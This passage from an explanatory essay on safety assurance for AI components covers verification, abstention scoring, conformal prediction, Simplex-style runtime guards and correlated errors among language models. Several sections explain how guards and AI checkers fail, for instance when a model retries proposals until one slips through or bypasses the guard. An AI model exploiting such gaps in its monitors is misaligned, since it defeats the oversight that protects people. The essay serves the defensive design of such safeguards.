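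Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One property they checked was that the network never advises the drone to carry on as if there were no conflict when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They proved that this held for most of the networks on all of the infinitely many inputs in that region. They also found that one network broke a different property on an input that random testing might never have tried.

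Such proofs are possible because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers. The result still depends on the sensors, because if the radar reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that suits the reported distance but not the real one. Proving a property of a single piece of advice also doesn't establish that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on how they move over the next minute.

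Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these programs, a tool called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's problems have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, although some of the questions about it allowed only a few pixels to change. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, still describes the formal verification of networks with large numbers of parameters as impractical.

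Faster verifiers would not solve the problem for medical diagnosis, because nobody can write down what to prove. The property would have to be something like "for every image that shows a malignant tumour, the output is positive". To state it formally, an engineer would need a rule that picks out exactly the arrays of pixels that show a malignant tumour. Anyone who had that rule could make the diagnosis without the network.

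Verifiers usually prove that an image model is robust, meaning that its label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out tricks like the one that made a model label the school bus an ostrich, at least for images close to those the verifier examined. But if the model misses a tumour in the original image, the proof means that it will also miss the tumour in all the slightly altered versions.

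Dietterich suggests that engineers look for bad behaviour instead. A network can fit two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and still produce wild values between them. Dietterich would bound the largest gap, for α between 0 and 1, between the network's output at a point on the line joining them and a straight-line estimate from its outputs at the two ends:

f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]

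If the gap is small everywhere, the network's output has no hidden spikes between the examples. This approach could work well for a controller whose correct output changes gradually with speed and distance. It is less convincing for images, because blending two mammograms does not produce a mammogram of a real patient. Dietterich also warns that methods for calculating the bound may not scale to large networks.

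Proof is therefore most useful where the property to be proved is narrow and the inputs are measurements. An engineer may be able to prove that a learned controller never commands more than a certain pressure, even if nobody can prove that its commands are good.

### Why language models guess

A component with a high error rate could still be useful if it abstained on the cases it would get wrong and passed them to a person. Language models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, attribute this partly to the statistics of training and partly to how developers score the results.

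Their statistical argument compares writing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid ones. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to sort them, because it would give valid ones a higher probability. Writing is therefore at least as hard as sorting, and the researchers prove that the error rate in writing is at least about twice that in sorting, minus some correction terms. Sorting is very hard for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model to give false answers to at least 20 per cent of birthday questions immediately after this training.

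Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. The researchers propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a chance c of being right can then expect

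c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering and zero from abstaining. The expected score is positive only when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs nine points, and it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

A comparison by OpenAI supports the point about scoring. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the older model higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

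Some researchers think hallucination has a more basic cause than how models are scored. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), prove that any computable language model used as a general problem solver must answer some questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both are right, because the proof applies only to models that have to answer. But such a program would be of little use to a lawyer with a new case.

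Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected on commercial grounds in The Conversation in 2025, arguing that users who expect a confident reply to everything may leave a chatbot that often says it doesn't know, and that measuring uncertainty properly takes extra computing. Xing accepts that the balance is different where errors have serious consequences, as in medicine or the control of infrastructure. In those fields, a customer can ask for a model that declines to answer more often.

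New scoring rules reward a model for abstaining when its chance of being right is low, but they don't guarantee that its estimate of that chance is accurate. If the model estimates a 99 per cent chance that a wrong answer is correct, abstention won't prevent the error.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a quiz on facts from fields such as law, health and engineering. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in late October 2026, gave a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, gave 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

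These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, not as a share of all the answers it gave. Suppose two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right. The one with a guess rate of 59 per cent gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, so 28 per cent of its answers are false. The one with a rate of 4 per cent gives one or two wrong answers and declines the rest, so fewer than 3 per cent of its answers are false. That is a very large improvement for a lawyer or a doctor, but still far from 1 in 10,000. The quiz tests recall of facts, and a model that declines questions about obscure facts may not decline when it misreads a patient's notes.

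### Abstention with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives abstention a mathematical guarantee. It works with any model that scores its possible answers. It returns a list of answers instead of just one, and the guarantee covers how often the list contains the right answer.

Suppose a model sorts scans into "cancer", "benign lump" and "healthy", and a hospital wants each scan's list of possible diagnoses to include the true one at least 95 per cent of the time. The hospital sets aside 999 scans with known diagnoses that the developers didn't use in training. For each scan, it calculates a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis. It takes the 950th smallest score as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, a new patient's list includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 20 per cent. A scan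 rated 55 per cent cancer, 40 per cent benign lump and 5 per cent healthy gets the list "cancer, benign lump", and the hospital can send it to a radiologist because the list has more than one entry.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scan is like the other 999, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any position among the 1,000. At least 95 per cent of the time, it falls among the lowest 950, and the list then contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the lists will then be long.

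It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new scanner or a different group of patients breaks this assumption, and the hospital may have no warning. Methods for detecting unfamiliar images have improved greatly, but Dietterich notes that none can guarantee to detect all of them.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. The lists could include the truth for only 77 per cent of a group that makes up a tenth of patients and 97 per cent of everyone else, and the overall figure would still be 95 per cent. The guarantee also averages over long and short lists. Suppose 60 per cent of scans get a list with one entry, and the hospital accepts those without a further check. All the errors could be in those results, making as many as 1 in 12 of them wrong. Statisticians have developed versions that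 give separate guarantees for chosen groups, but each group needs enough cases of its own.

Conformal prediction also needs more cases with known answers as the guaranteed error rate falls. To guarantee no more than 1 miss in 10,000, the hospital needs at least 9,999 scans with known diagnoses, because with fewer the method can meet the guarantee only by listing every possible diagnosis. Guaranteeing no more than one miss in a billion would take about a billion scans. The method is useful for deciding which cases a person should see first, or for guaranteeing an error rate of a few per cent, but it cannot show extreme reliability from a few thousand examples.

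### Two ways of working

The National Academies committee attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that the people who build learned models work separately from those who certify dangerous machinery. Its main finding is that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and will have to reconcile them if machine learning is to improve safety. The committee saw minimal interaction between them, and thought that machine-learning researchers seemed ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but the differences in method are easy to see.

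Safety engineers begin with the conditions in which a system will operate, list what could go wrong, and set a tolerable risk for each hazard. Machine-learning developers often begin with whatever data they can get, including data collected for another purpose, and try to build a model that works in as many settings as possible. The National Academies committee points out that this makes it hard even to tell which conditions the training data cover, because when images are compared by their raw pixels, every image is far from every other. Many safety standards don't deal with machine learning directly, and some forbid certain uses of it.

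Dietterich thinks developers can close part of this gap by changing how they collect data. They would divide the intended conditions of use into scenarios, gather examples for each one, with extra effort for the dangerous ones, and collect more wherever checks show that the model fits badly. A company could do this for a self-driving lorry restricted to certain motorways, but hardly for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no defined conditions of use unless someone restricts it to a particular job.

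Winther and Fredriksen question whether the component should have to meet the standard at all. Requirements strict enough to make a learned model certifiable would limit what it can learn, removing some of the reason for using it. They give the example of a plant that already has a verified safety system, separate from its controls. If engineers add a learned controller and can show that it doesn't interfere with the safety system, a bad command may stop production but should not cause an accident. The engineers then have to prove that the safety system is reliable, and that system is simpler than the learned controller and has a specification.

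## Can an independent guard make an unreliable component safe to use?

If engineers cannot show that a component is reliable, they can still try to show that its errors will do no harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops this idea for systems with learned parts. Engineers traditionally certify a critical system only when they understand almost completely how it works and how it can fail, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and place a guard outside it, preferably conventional software that engineers can verify by the usual methods. The argument that the system is safe then depends on the guard and needs few or no assumptions about the network.

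Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue, in a phrase from Winther and Fredriksen, that engineers should work on the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They think it is intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy, and difficult but possible to build a system that contains its errors. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, reach a similar conclusion about robots and vehicles that use language models. They want independent checks on a model's output wherever someone can formally specify the correct output. This condition excludes much of what people use language models for.

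AI developers often call any protection of this kind a guardrail. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) suggests that this idea may be too simple, and that safety engineering could offer more specific ways to control risk. The term covers both a verified program that cuts the power to a motor and a second language model that reads the first one's answers, and these deserve very different amounts of trust.

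### Moving safety into simpler parts

Winther and Fredriksen use a modern car to show how a separate safety function changes the effect of an AI error. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a comfortable distance from the car in front, can use AI because a separate collision-avoidance function guards against crashes. If the AI misjudges a gap, the car brakes sharply and the ride is unpleasant. This makes the error a reliability problem, which engineers can tolerate far more often than a safety problem.

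They argue that the safety functions in this example do not need AI. Radar or lidar with a few simple rules can prevent collisions, and a car can stay in its lane by following a cable under the road surface. The cable might suit a bus on a fixed route, but no city is likely to lay one under every street. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise suggest giving an autonomous shuttle its own track, so it no longer needs sophisticated perception. Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can locate the drone, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back at the boundary, whatever the AI commands.

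A car in mixed traffic is harder to guard. Simple calculations can show whether a proposed manoeuvre would hit any object on the car's internal map. But the guard needs its own source of information about the road, because if it uses a map from a vision model that has missed a pedestrian, a manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian will pass the check.

Automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars by September 2029, is one possible guard. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for such a system within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. Outside those limits it may do nothing. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. Emergency braking can also trigger when there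 is no danger, which may cause a rear-end crash.

They would make such stops rarer by adding a learned safety system between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system, which cannot classify anything, would brake hard at the last moment. The middle system could detect an unknown obstruction earlier and change lanes. Nobody can verify this middle system either, but it only has to reduce the number of emergency stops, because the brake still provides the assurance.

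### How a Simplex system switches

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running system without endangering it. It has become the standard pattern for runtime assurance. It has a high-performance controller (which may be a neural network), a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that chooses between them (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*).

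The monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still rescue the system if it took over. The safe region is the set of states from which it could. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a wall two metres away is already outside this region, because no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller before the system leaves the region.

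Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a parked lorry that its vision model has missed. The lidar detects the lorry at 30 metres. The fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, after a delay of half a second. The distance it needs is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 metres

and the designers add a margin of 2 metres. The monitor runs ten times a second, and the car covers 1.4 metres between checks. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if at least 25 metres will remain at the next check.

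The learned controller can continue at 30 metres because 28.6 metres will remain at the next check. It can also continue at 28.6 and 27.2 metres. At 25.8 metres, the next check would come at 24.4 metres, so the monitor switches to the brakes, and the car stops 2.8 metres short of the lorry. This works even if the learned controller fails to recognise the lorry, and the monitor doesn't need to identify the obstacle as a lorry.

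On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 31 metres to stop. The same monitor would switch too late, and the car would hit the lorry at about 23 kilometres an hour. A monitor designed for wet roads would have to limit the car to about 46 kilometres an hour before any obstacle appeared.

The system also needs a rule for handing control back. If the monitor did so as soon as the car re-entered the safe region, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. Nesti and colleagues tested a solution on an upside-down pendulum balanced by a motor. Their monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the safe region. It switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network only after the index falls below 0.1.

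Some plants have no separate safety system, so the monitor and fallback carry the whole burden. For this case, Winther and Fredriksen would require engineers to establish that

- the monitor detects trouble and switches before the system becomes unsafe;
- the fallback can keep the system safe from that point; and
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

In the example, the wet road breaks the second condition. Winther and Fredriksen add that the design suits only processes that change slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

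### What guards have achieved, and what they cost

Nesti and colleagues also built a Simplex system for a small rover that drives along a corridor. A neural network steers the rover, while the monitor uses only lidar distances. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover completed the course without a collision.

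The researchers made the safety zones at the rover's sides smaller than those in front because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. They considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network's normal commands never exceed 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover didn't crash, but its protection at the sides depended partly on the network, the component the guard was supposed to protect against.

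*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, measures the effect of needless stops by simulating a car whose learned driving system failed to respond to an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car hit it in all ten runs, while the guarded cars always stopped in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, close to the car's path but not in it, the unguarded car finished all ten runs. The car with a plain guard finished only one, because the guard had no information about lanes and made emergency stops.

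Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the guard the lane markings that the learned system had detected. The guard could then respond to an obstacle in the next lane by easing off the accelerator, and the car finished seven runs out of ten. In a separate simulation with a different planner, the guard sent the planner the obstacle's position so that the planner could find another route. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs with the obstacle in its own lane.

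The lane information makes the guard depend on a learned output. If the lane detector wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane and the obstacle detector misses it, the improved guard may not brake where the plain one would have. Bansal and colleagues prove that their original guarantee still holds, but it covers only failures of the obstacle detector. They treat the two detectors as independent, although the same network produces both outputs. They also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move, except perhaps away from the car.

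Ten runs without a collision would by themselves rule out only collision rates above about 26 per cent. The case for these guards rests mainly on proof, and a proof applies to the real machine only if its assumptions hold for that machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicts where the robot will be and checks whether a fallback could recover it from there.

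In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres when the researchers injected steering faults. With the same setting and similar faults, the physical robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting ten steps ahead, or half a second, kept the robot within the limit in seven of nine test conditions, and only predicting fifteen steps ahead did so in all nine.

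A longer lookahead makes the monitor take over earlier, so the learned controller drives less. The researchers found the right length by trial, so the real robot's safety depends on tests as well as on the proof. In three runs on an urban course, they used a twelve-step lookahead and a neural network trained on human driving. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Computing time was not a problem, since each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4 milliseconds at worst.

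These guards prevented the accidents they were built to prevent, under limited conditions. A cautious guard may still be unusable if it keeps stopping the car in traffic. Winther and Fredriksen point out another drawback: a monitor that checks commands will reject any it doesn't classify as acceptable, even when the AI has found a better solution than the designers did. They prefer to monitor the state of the plant where it changes slowly, because this gives the AI more freedom until something starts to go wrong.

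### When the model can try again

The original Simplex monitor judges one command at a time. Many current systems work differently: if the guard rejects a proposal, the model produces another. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how this can defeat a guard that seems fairly accurate. Suppose that it wrongly admits 5 per cent of dangerous proposals, and that a model submits one dangerous proposal after another. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of k proposals is

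1 − 0.95ᵏ

This gives a 0.40 chance of getting past the guard at least once in 10 tries, and a 0.92 chance in 50. Ordinary retries have the same effect as deliberate attempts to evade the guard.

If the guard either admits all ten dangerous proposals or blocks all ten, ten tries are no more dangerous than one. If it never admits more than one of the ten, the chance that it admits a dangerous proposal rises to 0.50. The calculation also assumes that every proposal is dangerous, but the result depends on how many of the model's proposals are safe. Suppose the guard admits 95 per cent of safe proposals and 5 per cent of dangerous ones. If half of the model's proposals are safe, 5 per cent of the admitted ones are dangerous. If only one in a hundred is safe, about 84 per cent of the admitted ones are dangerous. The guard's error rate is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to establish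 whether the system is safe.

Wan and colleagues prove that a guard can guarantee safety for every possible model only if it certifies the whole set of actions it would permit. The relevant risk is the probability that this set contains any dangerous action. For instance, a guard might permit every speed up to 40 kilometres an hour after establishing that all of them are safe. The model can then make a thousand proposals, or choose the worst permitted speed, without adding to the risk.

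The guard constructs the set by estimating the range of states the system could be in and permitting only the actions that are safe in all of them. If it does this by exact calculation, a safety violation can occur only if the true state at some point lies outside the estimated range, with probability Γ, or the engineers' proof that the fallback works does not hold, with probability η. The chance of a violation is therefore at most Γ + η, whichever model proposes the actions. Developers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument, which they cannot do when the argument rests on tests of the model itself.

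This guarantee holds only if the model cannot bypass the guard. If the model can send commands directly to the brakes, the certified set offers no protection. The same is true if the guard skips its check whenever the model reports high confidence, since a high-confidence output can still be wrong. The estimated ranges for all measurements must also be correct at the same time. If a guard uses 13 independent measurements and gives each a range that is correct 95 per cent of the time, all 13 ranges are correct only about 51 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that engineers know which actions are safe in each state, but nobody has a complete list for a busy street.

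### When the guard lacks information

A guard may be unable to distinguish two situations that require different decisions, so it has to make the same decision in both. Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, and a child may be standing behind it. Passing at 50 kilometres an hour is safe if nobody is there and dangerous if the child steps out, but the car's sensors give the same readings whether or not the child is there.

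Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well a guard can perform in such situations. Three numbers must add up to at least 1: the chance that the guard permits the action when it is dangerous, the chance that it blocks the action when it is safe, and a measure of how well the readings distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the readings are identical in both cases, a guard that permits the action in at most 1 per cent of dangerous cases must block it in at least 99 per cent of safe ones, and better software cannot lower that figure without better information.

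The designers can still avoid the dilemma. The car could pass the van at a speed that is safe whether or not the child is there, or a fence could keep children off the road. Better sensors can also reduce needless stops. In the braking experiment, the lane markings did this by helping the guard distinguish an obstacle in the car's path from one beside it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

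Guards work best when the output contains everything needed to check it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person would need more than six months to read it at one line a second without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

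Nobody had to trust Claude, because Lean's core is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Failed attempts do not weaken the result, because an invalid proof does not get a 5 per cent chance of acceptance each time. Retries would matter only if the checker had a bug, since a model that submits enough proofs might eventually find one that exploits it. This is a good reason to use several independently written checkers. Mathematicians also need no fallback, because if no proof passes, the conjecture stays open.

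People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeros of a particular function all lie on one line, apart from a known family of exceptions. If someone defined the function wrongly, or worded the exceptions so that they covered every zero, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different or trivial statement. Someone also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. But these checks involve a short statement and the definitions behind it, so they take far less work than reading the proof.

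Engineers can apply the same method to software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a language model that writes a program and a separate verifier that tries to prove it correct. If the proof fails, the verifier can sometimes produce an example of the error, and the model tries again. The proof only shows that the program meets its specification, so if the specification for an infusion pump gives the wrong maximum dose, the verifier may approve a program that delivers that dose.

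### Open-ended tasks

Most requests to a language model have no formal definition of success. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that in correspondence, research and similar office work, correct answers are hard to specify or check for, and that checking will probably involve more AI. Some indirect tests work without specifying the right answer. An employer can submit the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and compare the results. This can reveal bias, but it doesn't show that either result is right.

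They want AI checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. A checker can be useful without being extremely reliable, which matters because extreme reliability may be as hard to demonstrate for a checker as for the model it checks. If a checker misses only 1 in 100 of the model's errors, it removes 99 per cent of them, and a hospital could support that figure by showing that the checker catches about 300 typical errors in a row. The checker may also have an easier task than the model. For example, finding out whether a summary mentions a drug that is absent from the patient's notes is easier than writing the summary.

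That evidence would apply only to errors like those in the test. An AI checker may miss the errors that a similar model tends to make, and each retry is another chance for the model to make an error that the checker misses. Such a checker can make errors rarer, but it cannot give the kind of guarantee that a proof checker or a verified brake can.

### Where checking is easier than producing

An independent guard can make an unreliable component safe to use if someone can write a specification for the component's output, and if checking an output against it is easier and more reliable than producing one. The system also needs a safe fallback for when the guard rejects an output. The three example pipelines meet these conditions to different degrees.

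A few lines of arithmetic can check that a self-driving car is always able to stop within the space its lidar shows to be clear. This check is much simpler than driving through a city, which takes a large learned model, and braking is usually a reasonable fallback. But the check does not cover a cyclist who swerves into the car's path or a vehicle that approaches from the side. Adding more checks extends the protection, but each needs reliable information about the road and may cause more needless stops.

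The checking of a court brief is easier to divide between software and a lawyer. Software can look up whether each cited case exists and whether the quoted words appear in it, which is far easier and more reliable than writing the brief. No comparable rule can establish that a judgment supports the lawyer's argument or that the brief hasn't left out a better argument, so a lawyer has to judge those points, and usually has enough time to do so.

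An independent guard can do the least in breast screening. Software can check that an image is sharp and comes from a scanner on which the hospital has tested the model. It cannot check a "no cancer" result against a rule, because no known rule identifies every tumour. A biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious finding is cancer, but no clinic would perform one on every woman the model clears. To catch missed tumours, the clinic has to rely on another model or a radiologist, and either may miss the same tumours.

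## Does adding more models give real redundancy?

Suppose a screening clinic has a model that misses 10 per cent of cancers and adds a second model that also misses 10 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, both models will miss only 1 per cent of cancers. If they miss the same cancers, the second model adds nothing. The benefit depends on how often both are wrong about the same patient, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs reliable by writing several versions of each.

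### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a million runs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already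 been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The programmers had made similar mistakes. The program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. It could do this by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one programmer allowed for only one of those values. One version with this fault failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another version with the fault failed.

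Critics objected that students had written the programs, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) makes the better objection that the task may have been close to a worst case. Its specification joins many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition changes the result only when all the others are false. Unrelated errors in different programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs. In two later experiments that Bishop reviews, a vote of three programs failed about 4 and 13 times less often than a single version, although shared faults still limited the gain.

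### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two versions, chosen separately, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

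P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be the square of their mean failure probability. The model adds the variance in failure probability across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose that a version fails on 90 per cent of cases with probability 0.001 and on the other 10 per cent with probability 0.1. Its mean failure probability is 0.0109, and the square of that is about 0.00012. The true probability that two versions both fail is

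0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010

or about 0.1 per cent, roughly eight times what independence predicts. Almost all of the joint failures come from the hard tenth of cases.

The same assumptions give these rates of wrong results for a program with a yes-or-no output:

| Arrangement | If failures were independent | With some cases harder |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Two versions, system stops if they disagree | 0.012% | 0.10% |
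| Majority vote of three versions | 0.035% | 0.28% |

The pair is safer than the vote, but it stops in about 2 per cent of cases. Swedish railways could accept stops in the Gothenburg area, where signals turned red if two separately written programs disagreed. An aircraft's flight controls cannot stop, so a disagreement has to trigger a backup.

Voting can also make errors more likely. If 60 per cent of versions get a case wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time and a majority vote of nine 73 per cent. Adding versions reduces errors on cases that most versions get right and increases them on cases that most get wrong.

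Engineers rarely know how difficulty varies across cases, so they usually can't put numbers into the formula. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several versions can be expected to improve reliability somewhat, but that the size of the improvement in a given system is hard to tell. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify the assumption of independence for the most critical systems.

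### Language models share errors

Cost used to discourage N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models now write code cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again. Developers also ask several language models the same question and take the majority answer, or use one model to check another. Since these models have similar training, the same cases may well be hard for all of them.

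*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may be an artefact of the questions, since good models will all appear to make the same mistake if the answer key is wrong or one wrong option is especially plausible.

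Choosing a checker from another company may achieve little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models judging the same statements both accepted a false one. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Joint errors depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation, so choosing a more accurate checker may help more than choosing one from a different family.

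A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Both kinds of model graded essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already graded. When Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Most of the models graded more strictly than people on most of the rating scales, which may explain part of the overlap.

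### What a vote can gain

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a limit on the accuracy of voting and routing. In voting, the models' most common answer is used, while a router is a program that picks one model to answer each question. If every model is wrong about a question, both methods are wrong too, so neither can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions that all the models get wrong. The limit doesn't apply to a method that can build a new answer out of several wrong ones.

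Chen measured β with 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All the models failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote or router could score above 94.8 per cent. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure may also be too high, because Chen's automatic grading may have marked some correct answers as wrong. The best single model scored only 83.6 per cent, although leading models had scored well above 90 per cent on this test by 2025.

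On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right every time, but when Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. A lawyer or doctor usually needs a written answer, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of models look safer than it is.

Developers often measure how strongly the errors of each pair of models are correlated, but the co-failure rate can't be calculated from those correlations. Suppose three models answer the same four questions and each gets two wrong. If the first fails on questions 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If the third fails on 2 and 3 instead, each pair still shares exactly one failure, but there is no question that all three get wrong. A hospital that wants the co-failure rate has to count the cases that every model gets wrong.

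Even below the limit, a vote may gain little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

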